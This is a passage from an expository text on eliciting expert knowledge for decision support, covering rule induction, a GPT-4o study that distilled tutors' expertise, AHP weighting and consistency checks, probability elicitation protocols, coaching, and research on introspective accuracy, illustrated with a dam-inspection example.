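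The induced rules also contain things a pathologist would probably not say. The rule for purple seed stain can be met in two ways, and the second requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of purple. That may be enough to distinguish the disease from the others in the study, but a farmer whose plants had some other seed disease could get a confident wrong answer.

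There are several reasons for caution about the size of the gap. Pathologists supplied the diagnoses the program learned from, and apparently the test diagnoses too, so the 97.6 percent figure measures agreement with experts. The researchers experimented to find the best threshold and the best way of combining signs for each set of rules. They also recommended using the scores to decide which rules needed more work, so the stated rules may not have had the long correction against cases that MYCIN's rules had.

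Outsiders have had trouble repeating the comparison. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) includes notes by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who tried the stated rules on the public copy of the data and could not reproduce the published results. In 144 cases the plant was recorded as having a normal stem that had fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped "yes" and "no". For one leaf disease, the stated rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The public copy differed from the original data, so her difficulties do not refute the 1980 result, but they make it hard to check.

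One of the 1986 tests by Michalski and colleagues was to predict whether breast cancer had returned within five years of an operation. Five specialists were correct 64 percent of the time. The full set of induced rules was correct 60 percent of the time, and a version cut from 160 conditions to 7 was correct 68 percent of the time. But those rules were induced from what happened to the patients, not from the specialists' decisions. The ministry has no such record of outcomes, which is why it needs the inspector's judgement.

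### GPT-4o and the tutors

Both of the older methods need a table whose columns someone has to choose. A language model can work directly from what an expert wrote or said. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho, Russell Funk, Alok Gupta and Mochen Yang (2026) tested whether such a model could turn tutors' replies into advice for beginners.

The researchers used conversations between mathematics tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a mistake by the child. A novice tutor had replied to the mistake, and an expert later wrote the reply he or she would have given. In one conversation, a child thought that Mike had 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice praised the attempt and gave the child a point. The expert also praised it, then suggested drawing four cookies and rubbing out three.

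An earlier team had used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors and had produced a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already old by 2026, 320 of the conversations with both replies, as many as it could take in at once, and asked it to extract how the expert teachers think. Its guide for the novices had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, it also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and one that had to have three steps.

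In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes with each guide in turn and with no guide. It then scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Replies based on the conversation guide scored 0.246 higher than those based on the interview guide, which scored 0.470 higher than replies written without a guide. Requiring three steps lowered the conversation guide's score by 0.093.

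For the second study, the researchers used an online platform to recruit 100 people per group who had never tutored mathematics. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions. Everyone studied three worked examples, and all but one group also got a guide. Each person then replied to five mistakes. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's for the same mistake, averaged over usefulness and caring.

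| Guide | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| From interviews with four experts | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.088 |

With the last guide, novices scored slightly higher than the experts, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so they may really have been a little behind or ahead. The difference of 0.517 between that guide and the interview guide is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o did about as well as the interviews without seeing any conversations.

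The model got something out of the replies that the interview guide had failed to pass on, mostly kindness. The conversation guide narrowed the gap in caring by 0.818 more than the interview guide did, while the difference in usefulness could easily have been due to chance. The four experts did include "Encourage the student" in the interview guide, but as one item in a long list of strategies. The conversation guide makes it step 2 and tells the tutor to begin with it. Part of the gain may come from this clearer presentation, and an editor might have achieved some of it by rearranging what the experts had already said.

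A further test partly supports this suspicion. The researchers replaced the guide with general tips on correcting students, taken from two college websites. Replies based on the tips scored about as high overall as those based on the conversation guide, but scored lower on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training conversations, its guide scored higher than the tips overall as well as on usefulness. The advantage in usefulness is the best sign that the conversations taught GPT-4o something specific to mathematics tutoring.

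All these figures depend on the scoring. GPT-4o gave most of the marks, and in the first study it marked its own replies. As a check, eight experienced tutors marked 40 of the replies. Their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54) than on caring (0.79). Usefulness probably matters more to a child who can't do the sum. The main results of the first study held when a Grok model did the marking, and when two Claude models from 2025 each did the whole job. They did not hold for an older, weaker Claude model, for which the interview guide worked better.

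Nobody measured whether a child learned anything. On the scale, GPT-4o's replies with the conversation guide scored 0.675 higher than the experts' replies, and beginners' scores caught up with experts' after one short session. Either a single short reply to a child's mistake does not take much expertise, or the scale does not measure some of that expertise.

Cho and colleagues point out that they studied only tutoring, where expert behaviour is fairly easy to observe. A tutor's reply is text, so the model had access to everything the child would have seen. The file on the night the inspector lowered the reservoir probably contains her order to open the valves, but it is unlikely to mention that a drain had gone quiet.

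### Developers who tried to leave the experts out

The hiring ethnography mentioned earlier is a warning against expecting records to replace experts. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years following the developers of a machine-learning system meant to help a large international organisation choose between job candidates. The developers meant to get the hiring experts "out the loop" and rely on the data alone. After going back and forth over how much of the experts' knowledge to include, they ended up combining it with machine learning.

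*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes one such system in more detail. The researchers spent 726 hours observing recruitment at a company they call MultiCo, which had more than 10,000 applicants a year for 100 trainee posts. Forty of its best employees played computer games that measured their traits, and an algorithm then scored applicants by how closely they matched these employees. MultiCo had identified its best employees from their appraisal scores, so the data that were supposed to remove human bias were themselves based on somebody's opinion of who was good at the job.

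The company learned from the data that its assessors tended to choose extraverts, although the best employees were less extraverted than average. A program trained on the assessors' decisions would have favoured extraverts too. The recruiters did not yet trust the algorithm's scores for video interviews, so they marked the interviews themselves, and senior managers made the final choice. Later, recruiters departed from the fixed cut-off score and managers overruled the algorithm's assessments.

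This kind of fieldwork cannot show that a hiring system without experts would choose worse people. The developers may have brought the experts back partly because they had to build something the organisation would use. The ministry would face the same pressure, since its official has to defend the list to engineers who know the dams.

### Errors and gaps in the record

MultiCo's extraverts are an example of a general problem. Fitting a formula evens out an expert's occasional slips, but a mistake she makes every time goes into the weights. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes a study by Hughes in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula for a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the formula predicted the actual yield poorly, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. The formula did make the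 mistake visible, so that someone could tell them about it. An inspector who has always worried too much about lush grass would find that out sooner from her own weights than from an interview.

A decision on file also depends on things other than the expert's judgement. Suppose the inspector marked Crowden "wait" one year because the repair money had run out. A program without the budget data will learn that dams like Crowden can wait. Later events may not correct this error, because her decisions affect what happens next. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from one table, serves it badly and gets a poor tip. Similarly, if the inspector has a sound dam repaired and it stands for another thirty years, the file will seem to confirm her decision.

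The file covers only what has happened. Bloomfield thought that induction was safest where every possible case is known, as in some chess endgames. In *Knowledge Acquisition, Representation & Manipulation in Decision Support Systems*, Michalewicz, Wierzchoń and Kłopotek (2017) warn that a new sample can easily contradict rules drawn from a small one. In thirty years the inspector may never have seen water reach the top of one of her dams, so no program could learn from her decisions what she would do about it. A language model would probably still write a sensible-looking step for that case, using material from other sources, and the engineer might mistake it for the inspector's.

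The engineer can fill some of these gaps by inventing cases, because bootstrapping also works with imaginary ones. He could describe fifty dams on paper, including some with water at the crest, and have the inspector put each in a repair class. For example, none of the five dams in the table has cloudy water and good filters, so he could invent one to find out whether cloudy water alone would worry her. But a dam on paper has only the features he thought to write down, and she cannot walk along its foot to look for others. When she asks about something he left out, such as whether the drain on the left is running, he will have to ask her to explain why she wants to know.

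## The view that experts must first learn the decision method

A group of researchers in Kyiv thinks somebody should explain to experts how their answers will be used before the questions start. For example, an inspector who is assessing a dam on paper and stops to ask about its left-hand drain is treating the exercise as an inspection. She probably doesn't know that her answer will become one number in a weighted sum.

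Sergii Kadenko, Vitaliy Tsyganok and Oleh Andriichuk, of the Institute for Information Recording at Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, build software that ranks options using weighted criteria hierarchies. Their worked examples include Ukraine's space programme, its defence industry and environmental protection in a large city. In *Problems of Expert Data Representation in Decision Support Systems*, Kadenko (2016) traced most of the trouble in working with experts to a mismatch between how they hold information and how the system takes it. The inspector, for example, thinks about wet slopes, while the program takes ratios as input. The MYCIN team had hoped that experts could ignore how the program combined their rules and found that sometimes they couldn't, whereas the Kyiv group assumes from the start that experts can't ignore how the program uses what they tell it.

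### The advice from Kyiv

The argument appears in the book by Dodonov and colleagues, and almost word for word in Kadenko's conference paper, *Usage of Decision Support Technologies in Information Security Domain*. In both, the expert supplies judgements, the knowledge engineer formalises them, and the software does the arithmetic. On this view, an expert who is new to the process should at least be told how the session will run, and ideally be given a thorough explanation of how the program will turn her estimates into a recommendation.

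They expect coached experts to find it easier to enter their answers in the form the program needs, and to trust the process more. The claim about trust is separate and has its own evidence. The book also recommends coaching the decision-maker. For the dams, the official would join the inspector's session, which is sensible because some of the questions are for the official to answer.

Neither text tests any of this. They don't compare coached experts with uncoached ones, or say how long a session should last or how an engineer can tell that it has worked. They note that Thomas Saaty, whose method they build on, and his followers pay a lot of attention to coaching. A later article in Ukrainian, *Узагальнена концепція технології збору і обробки знань для підтримки прийняття рішень* (Kadenko, 2025), still lists introductory training among the preparatory steps, but now adds the words "if necessary".

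Most of their other advice makes the method easier, so that the expert has less to learn:

- Keep the hierarchy balanced, with all the lowest-level items at the same depth.
- Give no goal more than 7 ± 2 branches, a limit they take from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on how much people can handle at once.
- Offer words such as "strongly more important", and let the program turn them into numbers.
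- Avoid near-identical questions. Checking whether every pair among *m* goals is compatible takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 of them.
- Don't let two goals with similar wording into the hierarchy. Let the expert pick from a list of what is already there.
- Before treating an item as the bottom of the hierarchy, ask whether it breaks down any further.

Limiting the number of branches saves the expert less work than it seems to. The expert must compare every pair of factors, and the number of pairs follows the same formula as for goals, so five branches need 10 comparisons and nine need 36. Kadenko has therefore studied methods in which the expert ranks the factors first. In one of them, the expert compares only the best and worst factors with all the others, which reduces the 36 comparisons to 15.

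The group does test some parts of its procedure. In *Reduction of the Number of Expert Pair-wise Comparisons During Decision Support*, Andriichuk, Tsyganok and Kadenko tested the order of the questions. They propose starting with the most and least important factors and ending with neighbours in the ranking. After a trial with 33 people, they calculated that they needed at least 68 respondents, and got 77. Respondents compared five to seven criteria in three different orders, then ranked the three resulting bar charts of weights. They ranked the chart from one order first in 56 percent of cases, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. This shows which chart people recognised as their own view, but it isn't evidence for or against coaching.

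### Three answers about the dams

The method the inspector would most likely have to learn is the analytic hierarchy process, which Saaty developed in the 1970s to resemble the way ordinary people make up their minds. Saaty's *How to Make a Decision Scientifically* sets out the steps. The user defines the problem, arranges the goal, the criteria and the options in levels, and compares the items on each level two at a time. The user then applies the resulting priorities as weights on the level below.

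Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, calls choosing the factors perhaps the most creative task in making a decision. Suppose the ministry has chosen three factors: the condition of the dam, the number of people downstream and the cost of the repair (a cheap repair scores high). The engineer now asks the inspector to compare them on Saaty's scale, where 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with even numbers for judgments in between.

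She gives condition a 3 over people, people a 3 over cost, and condition a 5 over cost. The program fills in the reverse comparisons as fractions:

| | Condition | People | Cost | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| People | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Cost | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Each factor's weight is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the total of the three cube roots. Saaty's own calculation uses the principal eigenvector, from matrix algebra, but gives the same result when there are three factors.

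Her answers don't quite fit together. If condition counts three times as much as people, and people three times as much as cost, then condition should count nine times as much as cost, and she said five. The **consistency ratio** measures how bad this is. Take the first row, multiply each entry by the weight of its column, add up, and divide by the row's own weight:

(1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105) / 0.637 ≈ 3.039

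Perfectly consistent answers about three factors would give exactly 3. The excess over 3 is 0.039, and dividing it by one less than the number of factors gives 0.039 / 2 ≈ 0.019. The same calculation for random answers gives 0.58 on average, so the ratio is 0.019 / 0.58 ≈ 0.03. Users of the method usually accept any ratio below 0.1.

Suppose nobody has explained the form. By the last question she is tired and marks the wrong end of the scale, giving the 5 to cost instead of condition. Or suppose the engineer hands her an empty grid. If she takes each cell to show how far the column's factor outweighs the row's, but the program reads it the other way round, she enters all three comparisons backwards.

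| Answers | Condition | People | Cost | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she meant them | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Last one reversed | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| All three reversed | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

One mistake is enough to reverse the order of the weights. The program will still flag the error, since a consistency ratio of 1.6 means that the expert's answers contradict each other more than random answers usually do.

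When she reverses all her answers, the weights are exactly inverted but the consistency ratio stays the same, because the check only looks for contradictions and the reversed answers are just as consistent with each other. Suppose Denholm scores 90 for condition, 60 for people and 20 for cost, while Crowden, a sound dam that is cheap to work on, scores 20, 30 and 90. With the weights she meant, Denholm gets 75 and Crowden 30. With the inverted weights, Denholm gets 37 and Crowden 67, so the ministry sends its crew to the sound dam.

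The Kyiv group has its own way of finding contradictions, which tells the engineer more than a single ratio. Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues (2017), in *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-wise Comparisons*, start from the fact that a few comparisons are enough to fix all the weights. With three factors, any two will do. Their program works out the weights from every sufficient set and looks at how far the results agree. For the inspector's single slip, it would find this:

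| Comparisons used | Condition | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition–people and people–cost | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Condition–people and condition–cost | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| People–cost and condition–cost | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Each pair of answers puts a different factor on top, so something is clearly wrong. The procedure then returns the comparisons that stand out to the expert for revision. It would still miss a complete reversal by one person, because every pair of answers would put cost first. Tsyganok and colleagues also compare the experts with one another, which would expose the mistake if a second inspector had understood the grid, but might not if both inspectors had received the same unexplained grid.

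The engineer can guard against such an error with less effort, and without coaching, by showing the inspector the weights. If she sees 0.64 beside "cost", she will say that it's nonsense, and they will find the error within a minute. This is a fair argument against long training sessions, at least for errors this obvious.

### Misreadings that look reasonable

Other mistakes produce weights that nobody would question. The advice to use words in place of numbers can cause one of them. When the inspector says that condition is "moderately" more important than people, the program treats it as three times as important, but she might have meant only 1.5 times. If she meant ratios of 1.5, 1.5 and 2, the weights should be 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22, and the program has given cost less than half the weight she intended. Both sets of weights put the factors in the same order and easily pass the consistency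 check.

The same grade doesn't even mean the same thing on every scale. On Saaty's nine-grade scale, 5 means "strongly more important", but Dodonov and colleagues also give a shorter scale on which 5 means an extremely strong preference. The group's current software deals with some of this. Tsyganok, Beselovskyi and colleagues describe a screen that shows the expert a picture of her chosen ratio next to the verbal scale, so she can see that "moderately" makes one bar three times as long as the other. This probably helps her more than a paragraph of explanation would.

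The group lets experts choose how many grades to use for each comparison, so that someone who knows little can give a coarse answer. When the program combines the answers, it weights each one in proportion to the logarithm of the number of grades, so an answer on nine grades counts twice as much as an answer on three (log 9 / log 3 = 2). The designers assume that people pick a fine scale because they are confident. But an expert who doesn't know the weighting rule may pick nine grades over three because the finer scale looks more thorough, and so double the weight of her answer by accident.

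The shape of the hierarchy matters as well. Suppose the goal "danger of failure" splits into seepage problems and surface problems, with three factors under each, one of them animal burrows. If the inspector rates everything equal, each factor gets 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17. But say she brings up burrows early, while the engineer is still drawing the top level, and he leaves them there:

| | Burrows under surface problems | Burrows left at the top |
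|---|---|---|
| Burrows | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Each of the two other surface factors | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each of the three seepage factors | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Burrows now count for twice as much, although she never said that they mattered more. The distortion grows if the engineer also links them to seepage problems, reasonably, because burrows let water in. The program multiplies the weights along every path and adds up the results, so burrows gain another 1/3 × 1/4 and reach 0.42.

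The inspector could correct for this herself if she knew that a top-level comparison sets burrows alone against a group of other problems, but she probably wouldn't know that without some coaching. Under the Kyiv group's rule about balance, the engineer instead prevents the problem by moving burrows down a level before he asks for any weights. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, also wants users to group items of similar size before comparing them.

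The group sometimes also simplifies the task. For decisions about a town, Kadenko describes a version in which specialists build the hierarchy and residents only say how much they agree with a statement, or drag a bar to show a share. Residents need very little instruction for this, but they also have much less say in what the model contains.

### Training for probabilities

If the ministry wants a table of conditional probabilities instead of weights, the inspector needs different preparation. Coaching in the analytic hierarchy process mainly covers how the program uses an answer, while training in probability elicitation deals more with the errors people make when judging probabilities. Three well-known protocols include this training.

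The oldest is the SRI protocol, which Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute published in 1975. It takes a single expert through five stages. In the first, the analyst explains what the numbers are for and tries to find out whether the expert has a reason to bias them, as would an inspector who has been asking for money for Denholm since 1998. The analyst and the expert then define the quantity so precisely that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking what they meant. For example, they would replace "the flow next year" with "the highest flow at the left drain between 1 January and 31 December, in litres a minute".

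The third stage comes closest to training. The analyst asks the expert what she is basing her judgement on and watches for familiar biases. If she saw a dam slump last spring, she may overrate the chance of another slump because the memory comes easily (**availability**). If she starts from last year's flow, she may stay too close to it (**anchoring**). To counter this, the analyst asks how the flow could turn out far higher or lower than she expects. He asks for probabilities only after that, and finally checks whether she would bet on them.

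SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework of Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, is a package of forms and slides for running a workshop with several experts. The facilitator explains that a probability here expresses a person's own uncertainty, so there is no official figure to look up, and teaches the experts the quantities they will be asked for. The median is the value that the inspector thinks the flow is equally likely to be above or below, and the lower quartile divides the range below the median into two equally likely parts. The group works through a practice question before the real ones. This training might have helped the engineer at Mountain Chute, who was uneasy with percentiles.

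IDEA, a protocol developed by researchers in Australia, stands for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". At an introductory meeting, the experts learn the procedure and practise on a question in four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range. They give the extremes first so that the best guess doesn't become an anchor. Each expert answers alone, sees the others' answers without names, discusses them and then answers alone again.

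Practice questions are most useful when somebody knows the answers. For example, the engineer could choose ten figures from the ministry's archive, such as the height of a dam the inspector rarely visits, and ask her for a range that she is 80 percent sure contains each one. If she is well **calibrated**, meaning she is right as often as she expects to be, about eight of the ranges will contain the true figure. Six would be only weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated person gets six or fewer about one time in eight. Four would be hard to explain by chance, and she could see that her ranges are too narrow.

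The case for this sort of practice rests on experiments that tested whether it carries over to later judgements. The worry with dams is that an expert can use the archive to check how well she guesses their heights, but it contains very few failures she could use to practise judging the chance of one.

### Coaching to find the words

"Coaching" has two meanings in this field. In the Kyiv sense, a coach teaches the expert a method, while in the business sense he teaches her nothing in particular and asks questions that help her say what she already knows. It is easy to cite evidence for one kind of coaching as if it supported the other.

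*Can coaching strategies help experts share expertise?* (Blow, 2005), published in an Oxford Brookes University journal, is about coaching in the business sense. Susan Blow, a coach herself, interviewed seven experts and six coaches, and used e-mail to question six executives who had received coaching. One expert, a civil engineer, said the biggest problem was "verbalising the solution". Several experts wanted help putting their knowledge into words outsiders would understand and getting it past office politics.

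Two of the seven said they relied on different kinds of intuition in different parts of their work, so Blow advises coaches to ask for examples whenever somebody uses the word "intuition". She would not probe the kind of tacit knowledge Polanyi had in mind, because attending to it can disrupt it. She also reports that programmers in one company ask a colleague to stand behind them while they explain a problem aloud, and that they usually find the answer before the colleague speaks.

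The study shows that some experts like the idea of being coached. Blow did not test whether coaching helped them explain themselves better, and one of her stated aims was to change what people thought of coaching. The study does not support the claim that experts should learn how a decision method works.

The Doctus system combines coaching of this sort with a knowledge base. In *The Tunnel of Doctus KBS*, Baracskai, Velencei and colleagues trace the system to a 1981 project in which Zoltán Baracskai judged business loan applications for a bank. He noticed that the financial indicators always pointed to success, so he visited the companies and found that he couldn't express what he learned there as a formula. The program he later developed with others uses if-then rules. In *Supporting the Competent Practitioner*, Velencei, Baracskai and colleagues (2016) say that practitioners usually find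 such rules much easier to understand than weights or probabilities. If so, using rules instead can reduce the amount of coaching needed.

Their client is normally an experienced decision-maker who also serves as the expert. The coach helps him list the relevant attributes and their possible values, then state rules until every combination has an outcome. That typically takes 2,000 to 3,000 rules, though a remark such as "if the filters are bad, nothing else matters" settles many at once. The program flags contradictions and then compresses the rules to about a tenth of their original number. Finally, the client tries them on real options, including some bad ones, because good options alone don't test the rules well.

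Suppose an inspector judges a dam by three facts: whether the seepage is cloudy, whether the filters are bad and whether there is a gravel bank. These allow eight combinations. If she says "repair" for all four with cloudy water and "wait" for all four with clear water, the program reduces her answers to two rules that mention only the water. She may protest that she never said the filters don't matter, but her eight answers imply that they don't, and she now has to decide whether she meant that. Velencei and colleagues often hear clients protest in this way and think that the most important learning usually happens at that point. They base this on what they describe as some 100 years of combined coaching experience and offer no data.

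### When the coach suggests the answer

An engineer who explains a method to an expert can also suggest answers to her without meaning to. If he demonstrates the scale with "condition is, let's say, a 3 over people", she may well answer 3. Blow concedes that an interviewer who redefines a key word affects the answers, though she thinks this is justified. The Doctus coaches go much further. By their own account, the coach looks for new ideas that he likes, often because a well-known thinker has endorsed them, and brings them to the client. The finished knowledge base then contains some ideas the coach brought in as well as the client's experience.

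The Kyiv software also gives the organiser a good deal of power. According to Tsyganok and colleagues, the organiser states the problem, chooses the experts and sorts their proposed factors into groups. He can also add his own factors and take part in the rating. Hnatiienko, another researcher in Kyiv, pays particular attention to manipulation in his study of how expert decision-making can go wrong.

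Coaching may also teach experts to adjust their answers to get a particular result. An inspector who has learned that the ratio should be small can make it zero by changing her last answer from 5 to 9. The weights become 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, but they are no more accurate than before if she doesn't believe the 9. An inspector who wants Birk repaired and now understands the sum can raise the weight of whichever factor favours Birk. Victor Yu tuned MYCIN's certainty factors to its threshold openly and for good medical reasons, but he could do it only because he knew how the program worked.

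A coach can teach the arithmetic without telling the inspector anything about what matters in a dam. He can have her choose a flat by rent, size and distance from work and, before the program shows the result, ask her which flat will move up if she makes rent more important. If she answers correctly, she understands which way the scale runs. She is then less likely to enter every comparison backwards, an error the consistency ratio cannot detect.

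Even without coaching, an expert takes cues from the layout of the form and the order of the questions, and she is less able than a coached expert to notice when they mislead her. The protocols also offer some protection against group influence. IDEA and SHELF have people write down their own judgement before they hear anyone else's. The Kyiv software hides who proposed which factor, and lets experts vote that none of the proposed wordings belongs in the hierarchy.

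This reply works for coaching in the method, but it is much weaker for Doctus-style coaching, where bringing in outside ideas is part of the service. In that case, the engineer would have to record which rules came from the coach so that someone could later remove them and see what changes.

A neutral example also doesn't stop an expert from steering the result on purpose. Dividing the questions is a better defence. Kadenko distinguishes estimating something that has a true value from voting on something that may have no right answer. The inspector should score how bad the filters are at Birk, because that is a matter of fact. The official should decide how much a cheap repair counts against the safety of people downstream, because that depends on what the ministry values and he has to answer for it. If he sets that weight before he sees her scores, neither of them can easily push a favourite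 dam up the list. He will also fill in the grid himself, so he needs the lesson about the flats as much as she does.

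## How much experts leave out, and whether technique matters

Coaching can show the inspector what the model will do with her answers, but it cannot supply knowledge she leaves out or correct an explanation she sincerely but wrongly believes. How often either problem arises depends partly on how well people can observe their own judgement, which psychologists have debated since the 1970s.

### The stockings on the right

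Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

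Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he wandered past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one had not.

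On this account, people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly have caused such a judgement, as an outsider would, rather than recalling the actual cause. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked the women how each had affected their ratings. For intelligence, where most people have a fair idea of what ought to count, the answers correlated 0.94 with the true effects. The correlation was −0.31 for liking and close to zero for two other qualities. People who had never seen the application, and only guessed how such facts would affect their judgement, did about as well on every rating.

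The engineer could use this comparison by asking someone who has never been to Birk why an inspector might worry about a dam like that. If the outsider gives the same reasons as the inspector, the inspector's reasons may still be true, but she could have produced them without remembering anything about her own judgement.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data concluded that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it. That is a fair point about introspection, but the engineer still needs the causes, because a rule that leaves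 one out will give wrong answers.

### What thinking aloud can capture

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory at that moment. Saying it aloud, or finding words for an image, does not change the thinking much. Explaining it changes the thinking more, because the speaker has to infer something she was not attending to. When the inspector says "Greener here. Soft", she is reporting what she is attending to. If she says "I look at the grass because it shows where the water is", she is inferring why she looks there, and she may be right.

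With practice, people have fewer intermediate steps to report. In an experiment by Dean and Martin, people learned pairs of syllables that they could connect through lists they had learned earlier. Most could name a connecting item they had used. A group that practised for ten more trials named fewer, apparently because the answer now came to them directly. An inspector who has spent thirty years examining wet slopes could likewise leave a good deal out of a commentary.

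The things people report while working can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, though sorting cards is much simpler than inspecting a dam. Ericsson and Simon also repeat a warning from the psychologist Karl Duncker that a transcript is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". An engineer who finds no mention of burrows in an inspector's transcript cannot conclude that the inspector ignores them.

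The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that many of the people in the 1977 review could answer without consulting their memories, or had to answer too long after the event. Others were asked for something that had never been in memory, such as why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. On both accounts, an inspector can be reliable about what she noticed on a particular slope if she reports it at the time, but she is likely to be less reliable if the engineer asks her afterwards what caused her judgement, or what she generally does.

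By that standard, thinking aloud at the dam is a sound method. The critical decision method helps by keeping to one real incident, but that incident may be years old. The engineer also asks what she would have done if the drain had been running, and her answer to that is a prediction. Shadbolt's question "Why would you do that?" is useful, but it also invites her to offer a theory. The engineer can still write down the answers as rules, provided he then tests them on cases.

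### Better questions and stated weights

Petitmengin and her colleagues tested whether skilled questioning can make people more aware of how they made a recent choice. They built on a Swedish experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them why they had chosen it. Most people gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

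In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated this with 30 students. For some choices, the interviewer kept the photograph face down while she led the student back through the moment of choosing. She asked what the student had looked at first and what had happened next, but never asked "why". Students then noticed 80 percent of the swaps, compared with 33 percent without the interview.

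The difference is large, but it isn't clear what produced it. The guided interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, and the ordinary ones a minute at most. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. A student who has spent half an hour recalling one face would probably find it easier to notice a different one, whether or not the reasons she gave for her choice were true.

There is stronger evidence on whether people know their own weights, which matters for weighted hierarchies. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, with nine attributes listed for each option. The participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these figures with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation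 was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less well than the people who had made the choices. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

About half the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) when these participants were excluded. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' view that people who judge well have nothing useful to say about the elements. However, the participants had the attributes in front of them and knew from the start that they should watch how they chose, whereas position on the table was not on anyone's list. An inspector comparing written descriptions of dams may therefore state her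 weights quite accurately but still be unable to name an unlisted cue at the dam. These studies also measured preferences, so they cannot show whether the inspector's weights are right about dams.

### Surgeons, programmers and nurses

Much of the direct evidence on omissions comes from surgeons, because teaching hospitals need them to describe operations to beginners. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the thigh. Four described it from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids to hand, and one had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who described it unaided left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions, and the one who had the interview gave a much fuller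 account. He may simply have been better at explaining, though, since he was the only one interviewed that way.

A study of another emergency operation, cutting an airway through the front of the neck, avoids this problem by comparing surgeons with themselves. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), the researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation and later interviewed them about it. They recruited three more surgeons for interviews and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the filmed lessons left out the following:

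| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Left out of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 |
| Actions | 27 | 14 |
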